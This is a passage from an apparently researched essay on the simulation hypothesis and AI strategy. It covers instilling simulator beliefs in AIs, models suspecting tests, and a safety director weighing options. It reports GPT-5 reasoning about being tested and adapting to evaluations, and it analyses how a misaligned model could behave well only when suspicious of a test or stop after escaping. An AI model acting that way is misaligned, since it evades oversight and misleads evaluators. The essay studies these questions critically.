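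Hostile simulators could have a motive as well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers an AI trained to make predictions and warns of anthropic capture, in which a malign superintelligence might run many simulations of the AI to influence its predictions. The paper mentions the hope that the AI might dismiss such simulators on principle, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. The AI would then need to distinguish blackmail from a genuine offer, or it would also dismiss Matolcsi's offer of planets.

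### Teaching an AI that it is simulated

Instead of arranging real rewards, developers could try to give an AI a belief that makes it behave well. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, calls his version "Simulation Theology". The AI would believe that our universe is a simulation meant to train humanity. Harming people would defeat that purpose, so whoever runs the simulation would probably shut it down, which would end the AI too.

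Habdank got the idea from research on people with psychopathic traits. He reports that those who believe in a God who sees everything and punishes wrongdoing behave much less antisocially than those who don't. In his view, ordinary training and monitoring make an AI behave only while it thinks someone is watching, whereas an AI with such a belief would always think it was being watched. He presents Simulation Theology as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that its account of the universe is true.

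Nobody has to keep a promise, so there is no question of who would pay to keep it. But the AI has to accept a much more specific story, for which its developers have no evidence. A more capable AI might notice both this and that its developers had a motive for teaching it the story.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) had already suggested that an AI that feared being switched off by simulators would have a reason to cooperate with what it took to be their goals. It also suggested that teaching could encourage this belief, but that it could fade if the simulators never seemed to intervene. Suppose an AI starts with a 50% credence in watchful simulators and thinks they would visibly punish a tenth of its misdeeds. After twenty unpunished misdeeds, its credence falls to about 11%. A simulator who waits until the end to judge the AI would avoid this problem,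 but the AI would then have no evidence that anyone was watching.

The content of the story could also cause trouble. In Habdank's account, the simulation exists partly to develop "resilience under adversity", so an AI that believed it might decide that people needed more adversity. The story also relies on the AI's wish to go on existing, and an AI without that wish would have no reason to care about the story. Strengthening the wish could make an AI more likely to resist being switched off.

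### Suspecting a test

Current AI models often suspect that they are being tested. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* notes that the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation it was in.

Suspecting a test is quite different from believing that the universe is simulated. A model that suspects a test thinks that engineers have given it an invented task, perhaps with fake files and colleagues. It can still believe everything it has learned about physics, history and the company that built it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* makes a similar distinction. An agent that wonders whether another agent is simulating it already knows how the world works and is unsure only of its own position, whereas humans who discovered that they were in a simulation would have to change their whole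 view of the world.

The suspicion is also often correct, since developers and outside evaluators do run such tests. METR was running them when GPT-5 reasoned about being tested. To know whether a model can distinguish tests from real work, we would also need to know how often it has the same suspicion when nobody is testing it. If, for example, it were suspicious in 95% of tests but only 5% of real tasks, its suspicion would favour a test by a Bayes factor of 19, and a misaligned model could behave well whenever it became suspicious. If it were suspicious equally often in both, its suspicion would be no evidence of a test, and the model would have some reason to behave well all the time.

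Promises like Nelson's and Matolcsi's try to create that second situation on a much larger scale. But a model that behaves well because engineers might be watching may stop once it has escaped, since any test by the engineers is clearly over by then. To influence the model after that, the promise would have to give it reason to think that simulators might have faked the escape as well.

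## Choosing an AI strategy when one may be simulated

The director of an AI safety institute thinks she may be simulated, and she has to decide how to spend next year's budget. She could spend it on safety research, a campaign to slow AI development, an appeal to the simulators, a search for a way out of the simulation, or help for people who need it now. The effect of each option depends on what kind of world she is in.

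| Option | Original world | Ancestor simulation | Exploratory simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Gains most, because it may save a vast future | Gains little directly if the simulation stops at the transition, though an original who reasons the same way does the work too | Gains little, because there may be no original and nobody knows what the simulator would do with a safer result |
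| Slowing AI | Gains time for research, but loses if a less careful developer takes the lead | Gains extra years of life if the simulator waits for the outcome | Gains the same years, but loses them if a permanent ban answers the simulator's question |
| Appealing to simulators | Loses credibility, and nobody is listening | Gains only if the simulators listen and can be moved, and historians would want to leave the past as it was | Gains only on the same conditions, and a reply could spoil the experiment |
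| Trying to escape | Loses the effort, because there is nowhere to escape to | Could gain a life beyond the end of the simulation, or make the owners end it sooner | Has the same possible gain, but a simulator that studies dangerous AIs would guard against escapes |
| Near-term benefits | Gains for people alive now, who are a tiny share of the future | Gains for every conscious person it reaches, if the simulation lasts long enough | Gains just as much, even if no original ever lived |

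### From 10% to 90%

To compare the options, suppose near-term help is worth 1 in every kind of world. In the original world, safety research is worth 1,000 and slowing AI is worth 300, since a campaign may fail or backfire. In a simulation, safety research is worth nothing, and slowing AI is worth 2 because people live a little longer. A public appeal or escape attempt is worth -10 in the original world because it makes the institute look foolish, and in a simulation it is as likely to do harm as good. All these values are illustrative.

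| Option | Value in the original world | Value in a simulation | Expected value at 10% simulated | Expected value at 90% simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Slowing AI | 300 | 2 | 270 | 32 |
| Near-term benefits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Appeal or escape attempt | −10 | 0 | −9 | −1 |

The options rank in the same order in both columns. Safety research loses eight ninths of its value when her credence that she is simulated rises from 10% to 90%, but its lead at 10% is large enough to keep it first. Slowing AI becomes more valuable than safety research only above 99.7%, and near-term help only above 99.9%.

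If *p* is the chance of being simulated, an option that works only in the original world is the better choice only if it is worth more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as much there as an option that works everywhere. This threshold is about 1.1 times when *p* is 10% and ten times when *p* is 90%. A director who doubted that she could influence AI, and thought safety research only five times as valuable as near-term help, would therefore switch to near-term help once *p* exceeded 80%.

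These figures treat her as one person. If she chooses for all her copies at once, near-term help counts once for each of them. Suppose she has 125,000 copies if anyone runs such simulations, and none otherwise. Safety research then has to be worth 12,501 times as much as near-term help if she thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulations exist, and 112,501 times as much if she thinks there is a 90% chance. The change of credence alters her decision only if the actual ratio is between these two thresholds. If safety research is worth only 1,000 times as much, near-term help is better at both credences, and if it is worth 10³¹ times as much, as follows from Tomasik's inputs, safety research is better at both.

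For most values of the lead, this supports Robert Miles's comment on *Our Reality* that he would follow about the same policy whether or not he was simulated. He reasoned that a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as the world outside, so the same actions make sense in both. But the same physics guarantees only the same immediate effects, not a long future, so the relative values of near-term help and safety research can differ between the two worlds. His conclusion still holds for the director because she could achieve so much more in the original world.

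Carlsmith similarly suggests acting as you would want an unsimulated person in your position to act, partly because your choices may match theirs and partly because you may be that person. He says he hasn't thought much about the practical implications, but expects them to leave more of ordinary life in place than people might first assume.

### Letters to the simulator

In July 2025, Miller and Turchin published an open letter to the paperclip maximizer that they think is simulating us, asking it to continue the simulation and make humans more intelligent. Because they assume it has no conscience, they argue that humans could be useful to it.

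Their best argument is that a mind with a different origin might notice mistakes that the simulator can't see in itself. They give the example of AlphaZero, which plays the board game Go better than any human but could blunder when researchers added one or two meaningless stones to the board. Humans could look for similar weaknesses in the simulator's plans, or act as practice partners before it negotiates with real aliens. Continuing the simulation would take few extra resources, they add, because the simulator has already built the Earth. If it still decides to stop, they ask it to explain its goals first and make them clever enough to write a better letter.

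Lermen thinks the simulation argument fails here. He accepts that we may be simulated, but says an appeal makes sense only if the simulators are listening to us and pleading could change their minds, which is a much stronger claim. He accuses people who make such appeals of defending the weaker claim and then acting on the stronger one. He adds that if the simulators cared about our welfare and were willing to be kind, we probably wouldn't be here. That last point doesn't apply to a letter that appeals only to self-interest, but his main objection does.

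An exchange in the comments on the letter supports him. A commenter asked whether a superintelligence could fail to think of these arguments by itself. The reply was that it runs trillions of simulations and ignores almost everything in them, so writing the letter slightly raises the chance that it will notice. But if it ignores almost everything, it will probably ignore the letter too.

Another commenter pointed out that a simulator could help people only in ways that didn't spoil its research. Any favours would have to stay in "dark corners" that scientists and journalists never recorded, and the commenter asked whether the petitioners were willing to live there. This objection applies to help during the simulation, but not to the request for a hearing at the end, when the simulator already has its results.

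### Whether the opposite would please it just as much

Even a simulator that listens might prefer that we stay silent, because it wants undisturbed data or worries that people who know about it will try to interfere. Turchin has given reasons on both sides. In the letter, he and Miller offer our having detected the simulator as evidence that we are useful, but in the comments on *Our Reality* he worries that the owners might delete people who come too close to the truth.

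Suppose that, if we are simulated, there is a 1% chance that the simulator reads appeals, and a 1% chance that a simulator who reads them would reward people for how they behave towards it. Then one simulated world in 10,000 has such a simulator. Suppose also that the reward is worth a million on the director's scale. The value of appealing depends on how many of these simulators would reward an appeal and how many would reward people for leaving the experiment alone.

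| Simulators who reward appeals | Simulators who reward silence | Value of appealing in a simulation | Expected value at 10% simulated | Expected value at 90% simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 10 | −8 | 8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | −9 | −1 |
| 45% | 55% | −10 | −10 | −10 |

At 90% credence, a public appeal is better than near-term help in the first row and the worst option on her list in the last. To choose, she would have to know which response is more likely from a completely unknown mind. Tomasik, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses the same kind of subtraction for ordinary projects. If he is 75% confident that an action will reduce wild-animal populations in the short run, he subtracts the 25% chance that it will increase them, which leaves 50 percentage points. For many questions about the far future he would be only 53% confident, which leaves six points. It is hard to justify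 even one point for an unknown simulator.

Even if a simulation is about to end, the people in it may have something to lose by appealing to the simulator. The simulator could just as easily rescue those who let its experiment finish, and people who appealed would lose that chance. Appealing in a private letter avoids damaging the institute's credibility, but it doesn't remove this risk.

One answer is to choose acts that are worth doing whatever the simulator wants. In an earlier message to future AIs, Turchin proposed a "great universal deal" among humans, AIs, aliens and the owners of simulations, in which each would help preserve the life and values of the generations that created AI. Humans could keep their side of the deal by treating other minds well. They would have good reasons to do that even in the original world, so it wouldn't matter much if no simulator noticed.

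### Being interesting

Miller and Turchin's *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (November 2025) makes a more public proposal, which is to use existing radio transmitters to warn other civilisations that Earth may soon build a misaligned AI. The message would tell them not to run code or build machines from instructions sent from Earth. It would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well.

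Most of their case assumes an unsimulated world. The AI might try to spread by sending malicious signals, which travel faster than any spacecraft. If the aliens had been warned, it would have to send ships. Suppose it sent them next year, at 90% of the speed of light, to a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. The aliens would have about 280,000 years to prepare after receiving the warning. An AI that foresaw this would expect to gain less from a takeover, so it might be slightly less willing to risk one.

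Miller and Turchin add two reasons that apply if we are simulated. Simulators might keep the histories with the most interesting developments, such as contact with aliens. The AI might also put off deciding what to do with humans until it knew whether aliens had received the message, and that delay would postpone the end of the simulation.

Neither reason seems strong. To find out how the aliens responded, the simulator would have to model them too. A simulator that only wanted to know what kind of AI humans build might prefer a history that took less computation. A reply from Andromeda would take at least five million years, and an AI is unlikely to wait that long before deciding what to do with us. One commenter thought the warning might equally make the AI hurry.

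They admit that the idea would seem strange to most people and could damage the credibility of the AI safety movement. A commenter sensibly suggested first asking the public, astronomers, congressional staff and NASA employees what they thought of it. If the broadcast reduced the value of safety research by even 1%, the director would lose 10 in the original world. The proposal should therefore depend on whether the warning would work there.

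Trying to be interesting to simulators can also lead to much worse advice. A commenter on *Our Reality* asked whether "muddying the waters" makes you more alive if simulators rerun uncertain histories most often, and the reply was "Exactly!" On this reasoning, a safety institute that made alignment reliable would make simulations of its staff less common. But rerunning the same people doesn't extend anyone's life in the present history, and if this is the original world, humanity could lose its future by keeping the outcome uncertain.

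### Pausing AI to make the simulator wait

A temporary pause in AI development, which a commenter on *Our Reality* suggested, is a simpler way to postpone a shutdown. It only requires a simulator that wants to know what kind of AI we build, which is the hypothesis's reason for the simulation. The simulator doesn't have to read our messages or like us. A pause could still backfire, because a simulator running thousands of other histories might drop the slow ones to save computing power.

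Suppose the simulation would otherwise end in three years, and people agree to a five-year pause. If the simulator keeps running the simulation through the pause, everyone has eight years left, and if it ends the simulation at once, they have none. With an 80% chance that it keeps running, they can expect 6.4 years, more than twice the original three. The pause shortens their lives on average only if the chance of an immediate end is above 62.5%. The simulator could also skip the quiet years and give people false memories of them, in which case nobody would gain anything.

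Five extra years for eight billion people would be a great benefit, but a small one compared with what a pause could do in the original world. There, a pause might save the entire long future by giving researchers time to make AI safe, or lose it by letting a more reckless developer catch up. These possibilities should settle whether to pause. The chance of prolonging a simulation is at most a small extra reason for people who already favour a pause, and it shouldn't persuade anyone who thinks a pause would make AI more dangerous.

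### Breaking out

Turchin's argument that escape could matter more than the physical world is strongest if humanity is almost certain to die out there. If safety research has almost no chance of working, its value in the director's table falls from 1,000 towards zero, and nearly any other option looks better.

But nobody knows what the director should pay for. The experiments that Greene warns against might reveal a simulation, but they wouldn't open a way out of it. Negotiation has the same problems as any other appeal. Turchin refers to a story by Yudkowsky about breaking out of a simulation, but it doesn't give the director a first step to test. In her case, the people trying to escape would also be much less intelligent than whoever was holding them.

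A superintelligence of our own would be the best candidate for planning an escape. But if the simulator plans to end the simulation before one exists, rushing to build one would only bring the shutdown closer, and if we are not simulated, rushing would be extremely dangerous.

Turchin also imagines a "meta-simulation", whose owners are testing whether people can work out where they are and hack their way out. These owners would welcome an attempt. Owners studying dangerous AIs, however, would have good reason to end the simulation as soon as an attempt looked likely to succeed. Anyone who accepts the usual explanation of why AIs would simulate us should think that the owners are more likely to end the simulation than to welcome the attempt. Compared with doing nothing, then, an escape attempt does worse than an appeal.

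### Living for today

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, argues that if few simulations last through all of human history, our world is likely to end sooner than we thought. He concludes that we should care less about our own future and humanity's, and "live more for today". Hanson's advice could justify pursuing our own enjoyment, but Tomasik uses the same idea to argue for helping others now. By Tomasik's figures, even a 0.01% chance that simulations are common would reduce the advantage of far-future work over short-term work to a factor of about 100 billion, which is still very large.

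The value of near-term help also depends on the kind of simulation. Hanson describes one that recreates a single party at the turn of the millennium so that a guest from the future can attend. It contains only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the guest goes for a walk, the program may erase the partygoers and create people in the street instead. In such a simulation, a donation to a distant country would help nobody, but being kind to someone at the party might help that person.

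If the simulation will end soon, there is also more reason to choose help that works quickly. A painkiller relieves someone today, but the value of a scholarship that pays off in ten years depends on the simulation continuing almost as much as the value of safety research does. If the director expects the simulation to stop in 2028, she can't keep her near-term value of 1 for every kind of charity.

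One commenter on *Our Reality* says that people who care only about their own experiences can just enjoy themselves, simulated or not. The commenter adds that this might reduce the number of their copies, since nobody would simulate someone who never made an influential decision. Even if that is true, working harder would only be evidence that more people like them exist, and wouldn't lengthen their own lives.

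### What these ideas can do to people

Carlsmith worries that simulation arguments make otherwise sensible people superstitious. He compares this to learning that your daughter was the only survivor of a plane crash and concluding that God is good and loves you especially. People start to fit the world into a story they have made up, with themselves "suspiciously, near the center". An argument that singles out people who work on AI is particularly likely to have this effect on them.

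The letter to the paperclip maximizer shows how this could happen. Miller and Turchin ask for a discreet but unmistakable sign, such as a large improvement in their wealth, health or intelligence. If 1,000 people made the same request, and 5% of people have striking good luck in any given year, about fifty of them would seem to get an answer within a year even if no simulator was answering. If a simulator answered one petitioner in a million, a petitioner's good luck would have a Bayes factor of only about 1.00002 in favour of that simulator. An unmistakable sign would be much better evidence, but someone hoping for an answer may mistake ordinary good luck for such a sign.

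Carlsmith says he would feel very bad if his writing about simulations made anyone less altruistic, responsible or psychologically stable. He would also regret it if people spent time on the question that they would otherwise have spent helping others. He still thinks the question is worth studying, and finds it odd to ignore a serious argument about our whole situation just because it doesn't change everyday choices like what we buy.

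Critch reports a more direct harm, having heard from a few people that thinking about acausal trade damaged the mental health of people they know. These accounts are second-hand and he gives no numbers, so we can't tell how common the problem is. He blames the way people usually present the subject, with too much attention to the worst imaginable trades and threats. He believes none of the supposedly dangerous ideas about acausal trade stands up to careful reasoning, and says he means this as a comfort.

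If he is right about the cause, some appeals to simulators carry the same risk. In their letter, Miller and Turchin discuss "quantum immortality", the idea that a person's experience always continues in some branch of the universe. They fear that switching off the simulation could leave people trapped in long and intensely painful states, and they ask the simulators to end it gently. A reader who became preoccupied with that possibility could suffer badly even if no simulator exists.
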